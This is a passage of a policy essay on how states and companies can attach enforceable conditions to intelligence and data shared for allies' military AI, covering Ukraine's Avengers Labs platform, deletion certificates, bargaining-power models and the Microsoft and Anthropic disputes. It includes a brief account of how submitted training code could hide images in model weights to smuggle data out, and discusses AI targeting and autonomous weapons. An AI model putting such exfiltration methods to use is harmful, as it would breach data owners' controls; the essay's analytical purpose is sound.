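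Deletion can come years after data is shared. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave about 3 million users' photos to Clarifai, which used them to train facial recognition models and has also worked for the US military. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reported that Clarifai certified to the FTC only in April 2026 that it had deleted the data, and told a member of Congress that it had deleted the models too. Clarifai did not answer questions about how many models there had been or how long they were in use. A settlement with OkCupid prompted the deletion, and nobody accused Clarifai of wrongdoing.

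The Clarifai case depends on the company's word, and an ally's certificate to a provider would be no better. A company that lies to the FTC risks penalties in its own country's courts, but an ally would face no regulator, and the provider could only complain or stop sharing intelligence. American enthusiasm for ordering deletion may also be fading. On the day of the OkCupid settlement, FTC commissioner Mark Meador said that people viewed such deletions as "the more extreme measures", according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*.

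### Is a trained model as secret as its data?

Classification rules could extend a provider's terms from the data to the model without a new agreement. Under the 2009 US executive order on classified information, generating classified information in a new form is "derivative classification", and the new material takes on the markings of its sources. A lawyer could argue that weights trained on secret images are such material. If so, the weights would inherit any marking that limits which countries may receive the images, and under the third-party rule the ally would need the provider's consent to share the weights.

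The argument is plausible, but no published rule appears to settle it. The order's language fits a report that repeats a secret better than it fits a model made of 25 million numbers, from which nobody may be able to recover a secret. An official could reasonably say that a model that only distinguishes trucks from tanks reveals nothing classified, even if every training image was secret.

The Pentagon will probably have to decide whether a restriction on data survives training. In March 2026 it was planning to let companies such as OpenAI and xAI train versions of their models on classified data, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. Previously, the companies' models could read such data but not be trained on it. Training would take place in accredited data centres, and the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data.

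Aalok Mehta, a former policy official at Google and OpenAI, warned that a model shared across the Defense Department could expose information to staff who were not cleared for it, according to Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data*. That concern suggests treating the model as at least as sensitive as the data it was trained on.

Classifying the model would give the provider a say over who holds it, which would matter if the ally wanted to sell it or install it in a contractor's product. The provider would still have no control over what the ally targets, because marking a model secret does not stop it from recommending a strike on a house.

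### Which conditions still bind?

A ban on training works only before training takes place. If the ally breaks it, the provider can protest or stop sending data, but deleting the files won't undo the breach. A deletion date has the same limit, and so does a purpose restriction that mentions only the data. The provider must also arrange safeguards in advance: holding back comparison images, marking the data, keeping it in a separate part of the training set, and recording every file that goes into a model.

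Other conditions can still bind after training because they apply to the model. A provider could require its consent before the ally uses the model for a new purpose, passes on the weights, or trains a student model from it. It could also require the ally to retrain or retire any model developed "in whole or in part" with the provider's data if the provider withdraws consent. Canada and Japan's treaty already does something similar for information that contractors generate from shared secrets. An ally that ignored such terms would clearly be breaking its promise, but to detect this the provider would need the training records and some way to confirm which model was in service.

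Cutting off the supply of data still works after training, but slowly, because the model keeps the abilities it has. CIGI's study notes that a model's training data can stop matching current conditions, for instance when an enemy changes its vehicles or habits. The ally then needs new images and will probably retrain the model anyway, which is also the easiest time to drop the provider's old images.

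Training weakens a restriction least when the ally stores the data whole, as with a voice recording in a comparison library, because an engineer can still delete the entry. If the ally has also trained a model on that recording, deleting it from the library does not change the model, so the provider needs a separate term for training even when it shares a single recording.

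## What changes when allies train on data they cannot take away?

Many of the problems with shared training data begin when the provider hands over the files. A provider can instead keep them on a platform it runs, let allies train models there, and release only the finished models. Ukraine began doing this in 2026 with Avengers Labs, the clearest public case of a state setting terms on data that allies use to build military AI. Ukraine has fought much of the war with American intelligence that came with limits, but with Avengers Labs it is the provider, and Britain and Denmark are recipients.

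### How the platform works

Avengers Labs grew out of DELTA, the battle-management system Ukrainian units use to share drone video and enemy positions, and the same defence ministry centre built both. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, Avengers Labs holds 5 million labelled frames, most of them from DELTA, and the ministry keeps adding more. The labels cover tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and several kinds of drone.

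Five million frames, or still images from video, would make less than two days of continuous footage, so their value lies in the labels and in the variety of flights they come from. Ukraine used them to train its own detection system, which processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. The ministry says the system spots 70 percent of enemy targets in real time but gave no figure for false alarms.

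Suppose a British company wants a drone to recognise artillery. In UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI*, Yurii Myronenko, the ministry's inspector general, says developers submit their training and validation code to the platform, which runs it. The training code sets how the model learns from the images, and the validation code measures how well it does. The company would get a model but could not copy the images. It presumably couldn't inspect the images its model got wrong either, which would make mistakes harder to diagnose.

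Keeping the training footage secret helps protect military operations. A drone developer for Ukraine's National Guard, who goes by "Walrus", told Euromaidan Press for *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* that the footage could reveal areas of operation, tactics and targeting. A model that recognises artillery reveals much less.

### From the March decision to the Danish agreement

Ukraine's government approved the project on 12 March 2026 in Resolution 310. ArmyInform's *Ukraine Becomes the First in the World to Open Access* (2026) reported that Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said the aim was to make drones and other systems more autonomous, so that they could detect targets faster and help with decisions. In April Ukraine announced a partnership that would give Germany data from DELTA and other systems for AI training, according to Antoniuk's *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield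 data to train AI* (2026). It is unclear whether German developers would use the same platform.

On 24 August President Zelensky and Prime Minister Andy Burnham signed an AI partnership in Kyiv that made Britain the first foreign state with access to Avengers Labs. A month later the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform. *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the ministry particularly wanted technology that keeps working with poor communications or no satellite navigation. By November about 30 Ukrainian companies were also using the platform, according to iPress.ua's *Україна відкриває союзникам доступ до бойових даних для розробки зброї зі ШІ*, relaying an article in The New York Times.

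Denmark joined in mid-November. Its defence minister signed a letter of intent on AI and data, and the Danish military's AI centre signed a separate agreement on access to the platform, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI* (2026). Danish companies and research institutions may take part. The two countries intend both their armed forces to use the new models, but the Danish announcement did not say what the models would do or when they would enter service, as B.T.'s *Forsvaret skal træne kunstig intelligens på ukrainske krigsdata* (2026) notes.

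### The known terms

The fullest account of Resolution 310 in English is Asters' *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector*, a law firm's summary. Together with statements from officials and press reports, it gives these terms:

- A company must have no Russian ties among its owners or managers, no business in Russia, no presence in occupied territory, and no sanctions against it.
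- Ukraine may admit foreign defence authorities, but not those of Russia, of states with serious gaps in their controls on money laundering and terrorist financing, of states under EU restrictions on military transfers, or of states on Ukraine's list of offshore zones.
- Nobody may have direct access that would allow them to extract, copy, transfer or publish the ministry's data.
- Ukraine removes identifying details from the data and releases it after a delay, so that it does not endanger troops who are still fighting.
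- Foreign developers must license the software they build with the data to Ukraine's forces.
- Every access agreement with a company must set the territory and duration of permitted use, any fee, confidentiality, a procedure for monitoring compliance, liability for breaches, a way to settle disputes, and whether subcontractors may take part.
- The defence ministry needs a permit from Ukraine's export control service to send military goods from the project abroad. The project's definition of such goods includes AI models.

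The licence for Ukraine's forces seems to be the main thing Ukraine gets in return for access. In March, Macaulay wrote in *How Ukraine is transforming its battlefield data* (2026) that it was unclear how Ukraine would charge. By November Ukraine was providing free access in exchange for the licences, according to *Украина открыла Западу пять миллионов кадров с фронта для создания ИИ-оружия* (2026), a summary of the same New York Times article by the Belarusian outlet Charter 97.

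The agreements with Britain and Denmark do not appear to be public, and neither do the contracts with companies. The published accounts therefore don't show where a partner may use its work, how Ukraine monitors compliance, or what the consequences of a breach would be. They also don't show whether the developers' licences give Ukraine the finished weights and the right to modify them, or only permission to run a program.

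### Humanitarian law, testing and use elsewhere

None of the known terms concerns international humanitarian law. Charter 97's summary lists the lack of human rights guarantees in the data licences as a concern about the project. The EU restrictions come closest to a test of conduct, since the EU imposes some arms embargoes over repression. Otherwise, a state or company that sells to abusive forces could pass the vetting if it had no Russian ties and was under no sanctions.

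Ukrainian officials promise human control. Myronenko told UNITED24 Media that AI detects a target and recommends engagement, but the operator decides. This describes Ukrainian practice, and no known term requires partners to follow it. It also fits poorly with one use the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine describes for models trained on the data, in which a drone enters an assigned area, finds a target by itself and acts according to "mission logic". Ukraine hopes to deploy fully autonomous weapons in 2027, according to Charter 97.

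The platform lets partners evaluate their models, and quality assessment is one of the project's stated purposes. But no published rule sets a score that a model must reach before it leaves the platform, or requires a new test before anyone uses it in a different place.

The second gap could matter a great deal. According to iPress.ua, the head of one company estimated that its model produced fewer than 5 percent false positives during training. Suppose a model flags 95 percent of military trucks and mistakenly flags 5 percent of civilian ones. Near a front line where 900 of every 1,000 trucks are military, it flags 855 military trucks and 5 civilian ones. In a town in some other war, where only 10 of every 1,000 trucks are military, it flags 9 or 10 military trucks and about 50 civilian ones. With the same error rates, about five out of six of the trucks it flags are now civilian. Operators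 can choose "trucks at night" from a menu of target categories, according to Charter 97.

Partners plan to use the work outside Ukraine. A defence source told Rozouvan (2026), in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*, that Britain was also considering the data for decision support. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* describes a pilot that combines Ukrainian data with British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors. The government planned to use the sensors first at a British defence site, to protect bases from "protestors and hostile actors", and suggested airports, prisons and railways as later sites.

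That pilot probably relies on different data from the drone frames, since it detects activity through cables. But on the day the two leaders signed the agreement, Ukraine's partner announced a peacetime use against protesters. If the agreement limits the purposes of what the partners build, it still allows a wide range of them.

Terms this light have a reasonable defence. Ukraine is trying to survive an invasion and wants better weapons quickly. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires Britain and Denmark to review the legality of new weapons, so Ukraine could leave that job to them. But Ukraine learns nothing from those reviews unless the recipients choose to share them.

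### The Dataroom and a commercial dataset

Ukraine set narrower terms for the Brave1 Dataroom, which opened in January 2026. Brave1, a government-backed defence technology cluster, built it with Palantir, an American data company. *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026) reports that companies use the Dataroom to train and test software on data about Russian aerial threats. The immediate purpose is to help interceptor drones find and destroy Shahed attack drones. At first, only Ukrainian companies had access, mainly because the data was sensitive.

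The Dataroom's content limits what companies can do with their models even after training. A model trained only on images of Shaheds and similar aircraft can't pick out a person or a truck, and a company that wanted it to would need other images. This limit comes from what the provider left out, so unlike a use restriction in a contract, it doesn't depend on the recipient's honesty. Avengers Labs offers no such protection because its frames include infantry and vehicles. Fedorov planned to extend the Dataroom to other areas of autonomy and AI, which would weaken the limit there too.

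In June 2026 the American company Enabled Intelligence launched a third option, a dataset with more than 500,000 hours of drone footage from the war. *Half a Million Hours of Ukraine Drone Footage Added to AI Dataset* (Zavadska, 2026) reports that it is available to NATO and Ukrainian users. The company promotes it for military drones, intelligence gathering and target recognition. Ukraine's rules for Avengers Labs cover the ministry's own platform, so they would not bind the company's customers. A NATO military that disliked Ukraine's terms might find enough similar footage there, although the number of hours is a poor guide to how useful the footage is for training.

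### What Ukraine can do before a model leaves

Ukraine can turn a developer away at the outset or any time the developer returns to train a new version. Under ordinary sharing agreements, security inspections come after the recipient already has the material. On the platform, Ukraine can stop the next training run on suspicion alone, and the developer keeps only the models it has already trained.

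The platform's operator can also tell whether somebody trained on the data, because it can record which code ran on which frames and take a digital fingerprint of the resulting weights. Officials have not said how much of this Ukraine logs. The platform follows guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and large firms audit it every year, but UNITED24 Media describes those audits as security checks, so they would not show whether a model confuses ambulances with supply trucks.

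Ukraine's engineers can read the code that developers submit, and the most obvious thing to look for is code that hides images in the model. A weight usually takes up four bytes, and changing the last of them barely affects the model's answers, so malicious code could store pieces of an image there. A model with 25 million weights could hide about 125 frames of 200 kilobytes each this way, and one with 10 billion weights could hide 50,000, or 1 percent of the dataset. Inspectors could block this method by wiping the last byte of every weight before release, though a determined developer would have other methods.

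Reading the code reveals less about purpose. Code that trains a model to find trucks looks the same whether the company plans to sell the model to the Danish army or to a police force that hunts smugglers. But the code does show which labels the model learns, so Ukraine could let a company train on artillery and air defence systems and exclude infantry.

The power to withhold a finished model could be Ukraine's strongest. The model starts out on Ukraine's platform, so the ministry could run its own tests on frames of civilian vehicles, or of wounded or surrendering soldiers, and refuse to release a model that performed badly. The ministry would need such frames, which are probably scarcer than pictures of tanks. It would also need to be willing to delay the release, and a ministry that expects a licence for the model has reason to approve a promising one.

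These powers depend partly on others because, according to iPress.ua, the platform runs on cloud infrastructure outside Ukraine. Encryption protects the stored frames from the company that runs the servers, but software usually has to decrypt the frames before training on them. The cloud company, or a government with authority over it, could also shut the platform down.

### After the model leaves

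Ukraine could keep the finished models on its platform as well and let partners submit images for analysis. It could then see every request and switch a model off. That might work for an analyst at a headquarters, but a drone whose radio link has been jammed has to carry its model on board. The September call asked for that kind of technology, so the models Britain wants most would have to leave Ukraine's platform.

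Once a company has the weights, Ukraine can no longer inspect, log or block what the company does with them. Ukraine's fingerprint of the model would identify an exact copy found where it shouldn't be, but not a version the company had trained further or a student model it had trained from the original.

The contract's required clauses on territory and duration could still restrict a model's use abroad, but Asters describes them as limits on the use of the ministry's software, and monitoring as a check on the conditions of access. A company could argue that the clauses and the monitoring both end when it stops using the platform. The project also counts AI models as military goods, so Ukraine might require a permit, with conditions attached, before a model is exported. But the rule describes exports by the ministry, and it isn't clear that a British company would need a permit to download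 a model it trained itself.

The licence for Ukraine's forces may also help Ukraine check the software. If it includes the weights, Ukrainian engineers can test for faults that the developer missed or kept quiet about. But they would learn nothing about a modified version the company sold to somebody else.

Refusing an ally further access takes effect as slowly as any other cut in training data. Without new frames, the ally's models would get worse at recognising new Russian equipment, but the ally would lose much less if it mainly wanted to recognise trucks.

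### Could intelligence services use the same design?

The design would suit satellite and drone images best. An ally could train a missile-site detector on American satellite images without keeping copies or seeing their full resolution or metadata. The ally would still take the detector away, and American officials would have to decide whether releasing it counted as releasing the intelligence used to train it.

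Models that score people are much harder to build this way. Ukraine supplies both the images and the labels, so a partner only has to bring code, but a system like Lavender learns from the recipient's own list of suspects. To train it on a provider's platform, the recipient would have to upload that list and probably its own intercepts, and few intelligence services would show an ally that much. Otherwise the provider would have to send its intercepts to the recipient, which is the arrangement the platform was meant to replace.

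A platform also controls only training, so a provider that moved all its training data onto a platform would still need separate conditions for the live feeds and reference files it sends.

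## When does the provider have enough bargaining power?

Ukraine can set terms for Avengers Labs because few others can offer an ally millions of labelled frames from a current war. Most providers have less bargaining power, because the recipient may have other sources or hold something the provider needs. Whether the recipient then keeps to a condition depends on what it expects to lose by breaking it, which is often very little.

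### Peer constraints

Legal scholar Ashley Deeks's *Intelligence Communities, Peer Constraints, and the Law* (2016) gives the most developed account of how one intelligence service can discipline another. Deeks uses "peer constraints" to mean limits that a service accepts from a foreign partner beyond those its own state imposes. She compares them to a price, because the service gives up some freedom to get the partner's help and may still be better off than if it had worked alone.

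In several of her examples, the United States receives the intelligence. Britain's parliamentary intelligence committee found that the Americans had honoured British caveats on shared intelligence for twenty years. Before the attacks of September 2001, Britain was already seeking assurances that the United States would not use certain intelligence to kill the person concerned or expose him to the death penalty, including when the Americans were planning to capture Osama bin Laden for trial. The Americans also dropped some plans to seize people with links to Britain after the Security Service, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, expressed concern.

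Germany put limits on the intelligence it shared with the United States after the Americans reportedly used some of it to kill a German citizen in Pakistan with a drone. The man had bragged about planning a suicide attack, and German officials had given the Americans his mobile number and the address of a café he used. Germany's interior ministry then told the domestic intelligence service to stop sending information that would let the Americans find and kill German citizens. When the agencies sent other information, they allowed the Americans to use it only for arrests.

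Deeks expects constraints to be strongest between states that generally obey their own laws, and when the recipient cares about its reputation among other services. She also expects them to be stronger when the recipient needs something quickly and has nowhere else to get it. If a terrorist France is tracking boards a plane to Australia, France will probably accept whatever terms Australia sets.

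The constraints sometimes fail. British officials once worried that American spy flights from a British base in Cyprus were locating Hezbollah militants whom Lebanon might mistreat. The officials repeatedly demanded details of the flights, and the United States refused.

Courts can make a provider's threat to stop sharing intelligence more believable. A British court dismissed Noor Khan's lawsuit over British help with American drone strikes in Pakistan, but British intelligence staff still feared that judges might punish them for sharing. A partner can lobby a minister to change a policy, but it can do much less about an official's fear of prosecution. The same fear led the United States to stop sharing tracking data with Peru in 1994, until Congress granted immunity.

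### What a recipient expects to lose

A simple model puts these factors together. Let $p_d$ be the chance that the provider detects a breach and $p_c$ the chance that it then cuts off the supply. $V$ is what the lost data would be worth to the recipient, and $G$ is what the recipient gains from the breach. A recipient that considers only its own advantage keeps the condition when

$$p_d \times p_c \times V > G$$

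If the provider detects 20 percent of breaches and cuts off the data supply after 25 percent of those, only 5 percent of breaches lead to a cut-off. The supply must then be worth more to the ally than 20 times what it would gain from a breach. An ally that expects to gain $10 million by training a targeting model on forbidden intercepts would keep its promise only if it valued the supply at more than $200 million.

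Substitutes reduce how much the recipient loses from a cut-off. If the recipient can use its own sensors or another ally to replace half the data's value, the data must be worth 40 times the gain. A trained model is also a partial substitute, because the recipient keeps it after the feed stops.

Delay also raises the threshold. A provider may need two years to learn that an ally trained a model on its intercepts. A government at war might count a loss as half as serious for each year it is delayed. A loss two years away would then count a quarter as much as one today, and the threshold would rise to 80. A short cut-off is an even weaker threat. If the 20-fold figure refers to a year's supply and the provider stops supply for one month, the threshold rises to 240. In 2024 the United States resumed its drone feed to Israel after a suspension that may have lasted only days.

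Mutual dependence mostly lowers the chance of a cut-off. Byman (2025) writes in *Improving U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Allies and Partners* that the United States gives South Korea signals intelligence it lacks and gets human intelligence in return. If Washington stopped sharing, it could lose South Korea's intelligence. This risk is greatest among the Five Eyes. A senior British official told Byman that customers in London and Washington seldom know which country produced a piece of signals intelligence.

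These are the thresholds for a few invented cases:

| Case | Chance of detection | Chance of cut-off | Share of value lost | Value needed (multiple of gain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20% | 25% | 100% | 20 |
| Recipient can replace half | 20% | 25% | 50% | 40 |
| Recipient can retaliate | 20% | 5% | 100% | 100 |
| Provider can inspect records | 80% | 25% | 100% | 5 |
| Inspection and certain cut-off | 80% | 100% | 100% | 1.25 |

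Nobody knows the real probabilities, and officials don't make this calculation. The model also leaves out recipients that keep promises from habit or because their own law requires it. It is mainly useful for showing which changes matter. A provider can't easily make its data four times as valuable, but it might make a breach four times as likely to be detected, which has the same effect. It can also ask for less, since even a weak threat may be enough if the recipient gives up very little by obeying.

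Reputation can give a recipient more reason to keep the conditions, as it does for the third-party rule. A recipient that breaks them risks losing other partners' data as well, but only if those partners hear about the breach. They may not hear about secret training on forbidden data, which is hard even for the provider to discover.

### Evidence from military aid

No study appears to have tested such a model on intelligence sharing, but research on military aid examines a similar arrangement. In both cases a stronger state supplies something, attaches conditions and can stop supplying it.

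In *Smart Conditions*, Dalton (2016) explains leverage by comparing the recipient's vulnerability with the donor's. A recipient is vulnerable if it depends on the aid and has no other supplier. A donor is vulnerable if it needs the recipient for something else, such as counterterrorism, and is therefore reluctant to carry out a threat.

Egypt had the advantage on both counts. After its army overthrew President Morsi in 2013, the Obama administration held back tank kits, F-16 fighters, missiles and Apache helicopters until Egypt made credible progress towards an elected civilian government. Egypt regarded its $1.3 billion a year in American military aid as payment for keeping peace with Israel, and it publicised its meetings with Russian defence officials. Dalton doubts that Egypt ever seriously meant to switch suppliers, given its decades of investment in American equipment. The threat to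 switch worked anyway, and repression in Egypt got worse.

The United States gained bargaining power over El Salvador's army during the country's civil war. The Cold War was ending, so Washington had less need of the army, which still depended heavily on American money. In 1989 the army murdered six Jesuit priests, their housekeeper and her daughter. Congress froze military aid after an investigation exposed the army's role. The two sides in the war signed a peace agreement in January 1992.

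Ladwig (2016), in *Influencing Clients in Counterinsurgency*, studied the same war because American policy kept changing. In an interview for Good Authority's *The U.S. needs a new approach to counterinsurgency* (2016), he said that the Reagan administration first gave generous support without conditions and got little reform. In late 1983 it sent Vice President Bush to deliver a secret ultimatum, and reforms followed, along with an election in 1984. When Washington relaxed its conditions, the reforms stopped. According to a 2018 NDU Press review of the book, which also covers the Philippines and South Vietnam, governments almost always complied when aid came with conditions and never when it came only with encouragement.

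This is the best evidence that conditions can work, but it applies poorly to shared data. All three governments were fighting insurgents and badly needed American help. Washington could also see whether they had complied because national elections are public, whereas compliance with a ban on training a model is not visible in this way.

*Bang for the Buck?*, a study of American military aid from 1990 to 2004, found that more aid generally went with less cooperation. Its main result concerns the amount of aid, so it doesn't show that conditions fail. *Foreign Aid and Policy Concessions* (2026) models another explanation, in which donors use aid to steady a recipient's income. Large payments can then go with small concessions even when the bargain suits both sides.

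Researchers also disagree about how easily recipients can switch to another provider. Reynolds (2025), in *Security Conditionality*, uses the cases of Mali, Niger and Burkina Faso to argue that conditions will have no influence, because weaker states will align with other great powers that ask for less. Miller (2026), in *Does the Security Assistance the US Provides Really Work?*, thinks the bigger problem is American fear of this outcome, because partners exploit that fear. Stimson Center's *If we don't sell it, someone else will* (2023) lists the problems with changing arms suppliers, such as the need for new spare parts and retraining, and equipment that doesn't work with what the army already has. It concludes that narrow conditions are less likely than broad ones to drive a partner away.

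An ally that changes its source of satellite images may have to adapt its software but needs no new mechanics, so switching should be cheaper for ordinary images than for fighter aircraft. An ally cannot switch providers for an intercept from a source that only one service has.

Cut-offs also affect later threats. *The Risks and Rewards of Arms and Influence* (2026), a dissertation on Iraq and Pakistan, finds that a client may give in, bargain, endure the loss or diversify. Its response depends partly on whether it has another supplier and whether it thinks its patron really cares about its security or is a "fair-weather friend". A provider that cuts off supply for reasons the ally thinks unfair could lose some of its power over that ally for years.

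Timing also affects bargaining power. Lawfare observes that conditions often fail when the United States imposes them without negotiation, or attaches them to aid the recipient already regards as its own, as in Egypt. A provider would do better to negotiate a ban on training before an intelligence feed begins.

### Satellite images for sale

Commercial satellite companies are the most obvious substitute for an ally's images, and they are now fast enough for targeting. According to the Russian news site Lenta.ru, an engineer at Vantor, an American company formerly called Maxar Intelligence, said in November 2026 that the company delivered images of targets in Russia to Ukraine within seven minutes of a request.

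But Washington has considerable power over American suppliers. When it restricted intelligence for Ukraine in March 2025, it also suspended Ukrainian accounts on a government platform that distributed Maxar's images. In July 2026, during the confrontation with Iran, the Israeli outlet MigNews reported that the United States was limiting access to commercial images of Iran and conflict zones. Planet Labs, another American company, restored its Middle East imagery that month, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026), but on 2 December the Israeli site NEWSru.co.il reported that commercial firms were limiting images of the region. American officials and members of Congress feared that Iran was using the images to target US bases.

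In Ballinger and Toombs (2026), *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn’t Want You to See*, Ollie Ballinger, a researcher who monitors conflicts with satellite images, explained that companies go along with such requests because the American government is their biggest customer. A provider with that much influence over domestic companies can stop them from selling to a recipient that breaks its promises, but it can't stop foreign companies.

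Closing the market weakens accountability. Researchers like Ballinger have used these images to document destruction in Gaza and a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. A provider that restricted images of a whole region to put pressure on an ally would also take them away from the people who check where that ally's bombs land.

### Allies want their own intelligence

When the United States suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine in 2025, other American allies saw how quickly their own supply could stop. The Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated from the global* (2026) describes a trend towards greater autonomy as allies reassess their needs and vulnerabilities. Germany announced in September 2025 that it would spend €35 billion on military space projects by 2030. Poland ordered its own radar satellites from the Finnish company ICEYE that year.

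In January 2026 President Emmanuel Macron said France was providing two-thirds of Ukraine's intelligence, whereas a year earlier Ukraine had depended mostly on the United States. Outsiders can't check the figure, and it is unclear what he was counting. A thousand satellite images may be less useful than one warning of a missile launch. Still, if he was even roughly right, a second American suspension of intelligence sharing would harm Ukraine less than the first.

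Allies can't quickly replace all the intelligence they get from the United States because, as Byman notes, access and capabilities can take years to build. American leverage will therefore probably decline slowly, though faster for images than for intercepts.

States outside the alliances are making similar moves. Iran switched from GPS, the American satellite navigation system, to China's BeiDou in June 2025, according to Small Wars Journal. Analysts at Harvard's Belfer Center argue that the change made Iranian missiles and drones much more precise.

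Cutting off intelligence for one purpose can weaken the threat of doing so for another. The United States suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine while seeking a ceasefire, which gave every ally a reason to look for substitutes. If Washington later threatens to stop sharing intelligence with one of them over civilian deaths, the threat will carry less weight.

On the other hand, allies that build their own intelligence capabilities can withhold what they collect. A stronger European service could attach conditions to the intelligence it sends the United States, as Britain did with its caveats.

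### Would withholding intelligence kill more civilians?

A cut-off may hurt the people it is supposed to protect, because an ally that loses good intelligence may keep bombing with worse intelligence. Jim Mattis, then US defence secretary, wrote to congressional leaders in March 2018 that new restrictions on American support for the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen could increase civilian casualties.

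The objection is plausible, and there is some evidence for it. Ukraine's precision strikes reportedly suffered when the United States stopped providing coordinates in 2025. Live drone video can show a family walking into a building minutes before a strike, and American officials cut a feed of this kind to Israel in 2024. There is no public account of whether Israeli strikes became less accurate during that suspension.

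Yemen is also evidence against the objection. The United States gave the coalition lists of places it should not hit. In August 2016 the coalition destroyed a listed bridge that carried food and aid from the port of Hodeidah towards the capital. That December the Obama administration stopped a sale of guidance kits for bombs because officials thought the main problem was how the coalition chose its targets, which more accurate bombs would not fix.

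Better intelligence can also increase the number of strikes. Suppose an ally without a provider's data carries out 100 strikes that kill an average of three civilians each, so 300 civilians die. With the data, the average falls to two, but the ally finds and strikes twice as many targets, so 400 die. In general, intelligence that cuts civilian deaths per strike by a third reduces total civilian deaths only if the number of strikes rises by less than half.

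For AI targeting systems, the number of strikes may matter most, because software can greatly speed up the search for targets, as it reportedly did in Gaza. Bulk data that helps software find new targets is therefore the most likely to raise total deaths, while a live view of a chosen target is the most likely to reduce them. A provider could withhold bulk data and keep sending live views, along with the locations of hospitals, shelters and aid convoys.

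That would answer much of the objection, but not all of it. Information meant to protect people can also permit a strike, as British reports on hostages in Gaza could have done. A recipient that knows its provider worries about accuracy can use that worry to resist a cut-off. In the model, the objection lowers the chance that the provider will act, even when the ally would not have become less careful.

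### When the supplier is a company

Companies also supply allies' military AI, and two recent disputes show how well their conditions work. Microsoft's terms of service prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. In August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Intelligence sources said officers had used the calls to help identify bombing targets in Gaza.

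Microsoft examined its own business records because its privacy commitments kept it from reading the customer's files. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the records supported parts of the reporting and that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He acknowledged that the journalists' sources had information Microsoft could not see.

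This came about seven weeks after the story, much faster than the State Department's stalled reviews of civilian harm. Outsiders had supplied all three parts of accountability, but the consequence was limited. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved the data out of a Dutch data centre within days of the first story and, according to sources, planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. In the model's terms, Microsoft cut off the service, but its customer had a substitute ready.

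Anthropic, an American AI company, had a customer with power over it, the US government. Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that a federal appeals court had upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, and that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case. The Pentagon also had other suppliers, including OpenAI and xAI.

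According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

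States have more protection than companies when they set conditions. An ally can't put the United States on a list of risky suppliers and expect an American court to enforce it, and a government with the only good satellite coverage of a region has no competitors there. But the Pentagon's objection applies to data as well as software. To enforce a condition, a provider needs some way to see or stop what the recipient does, and a defence ministry may look for another supplier because of that power.

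## What would an enforceable condition on military AI contain, and who could check it?

Even a provider of intelligence with plenty of bargaining power can waste it on a condition that hardly anyone can check, such as an ally's promise of "lawful use". If the provider instead asks for test results before the ally puts a model into service, both sides will know whether the results arrived. Governments and researchers have proposed many specific demands like this, mainly for armies that buy or build their own software, but a provider of intelligence could borrow several.

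### Proposals and rules for military AI

In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) argue that the contract is a critical chance to make principles binding. An army has to turn a principle such as "reliability" into requirements that engineers can test and lawyers can write down, such as an acceptable error rate, a set of documents or a test procedure. The contract settles what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who answers for failures. Armies find it difficult to add such terms later.

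Their advice on testing is harder for a provider of intelligence to follow. They warn that a state can't simply accept a supplier's claims and needs its own engineers or trusted outside evaluators. A buyer can run the software it receives, but a provider of intelligence can see what its ally built only if the ally agrees.

Military software also changes quickly. Under Britain's procurement model, adopted in 2024, it is normal to field a basic version and improve it in use, so an approval given in March may be a poor guide to the version in service in June. Goussac and Boulanin suggest that contracts require fresh assessments as a system evolves. Existing law doesn't clearly require them. The 1977 protocol requires states to review new weapons but doesn't define "new" or "weapon", so an ally could argue that decision-support software isn't a weapon, or that an update isn't new.

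Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), written for UN talks in Geneva that June, calls for an immediate moratorium on basing targeting decisions on any AI system until states have met several conditions. Systems that contribute to the use of force must not use unreliable data or data gathered in breach of human rights. Their outputs must be traceable and explainable, and the systems must not work faster or at a larger scale than their users can follow.

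No single provider of intelligence can impose a worldwide moratorium, but it could write a narrower one into its own agreement, barring strikes based only on an AI system's output. A requirement that data be lawful and accurate would also bind the provider, since its own intercepts may be unlawful or wrong. Human Rights Watch also warns that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another.

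Governments have agreed to terms weaker than an enforceable condition. The US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, of November 2023, is not legally binding. Under it, states should give military AI explicit, well-defined uses, test it rigorously, and let their own defence personnel audit its data sources and design documents. Human Rights Watch objects that abstract language about "responsibility" in such texts can obscure states' existing duties under international law. For a country providing intelligence, the bigger gap is that the audit is internal, so a state can comply fully without showing an ally anything.

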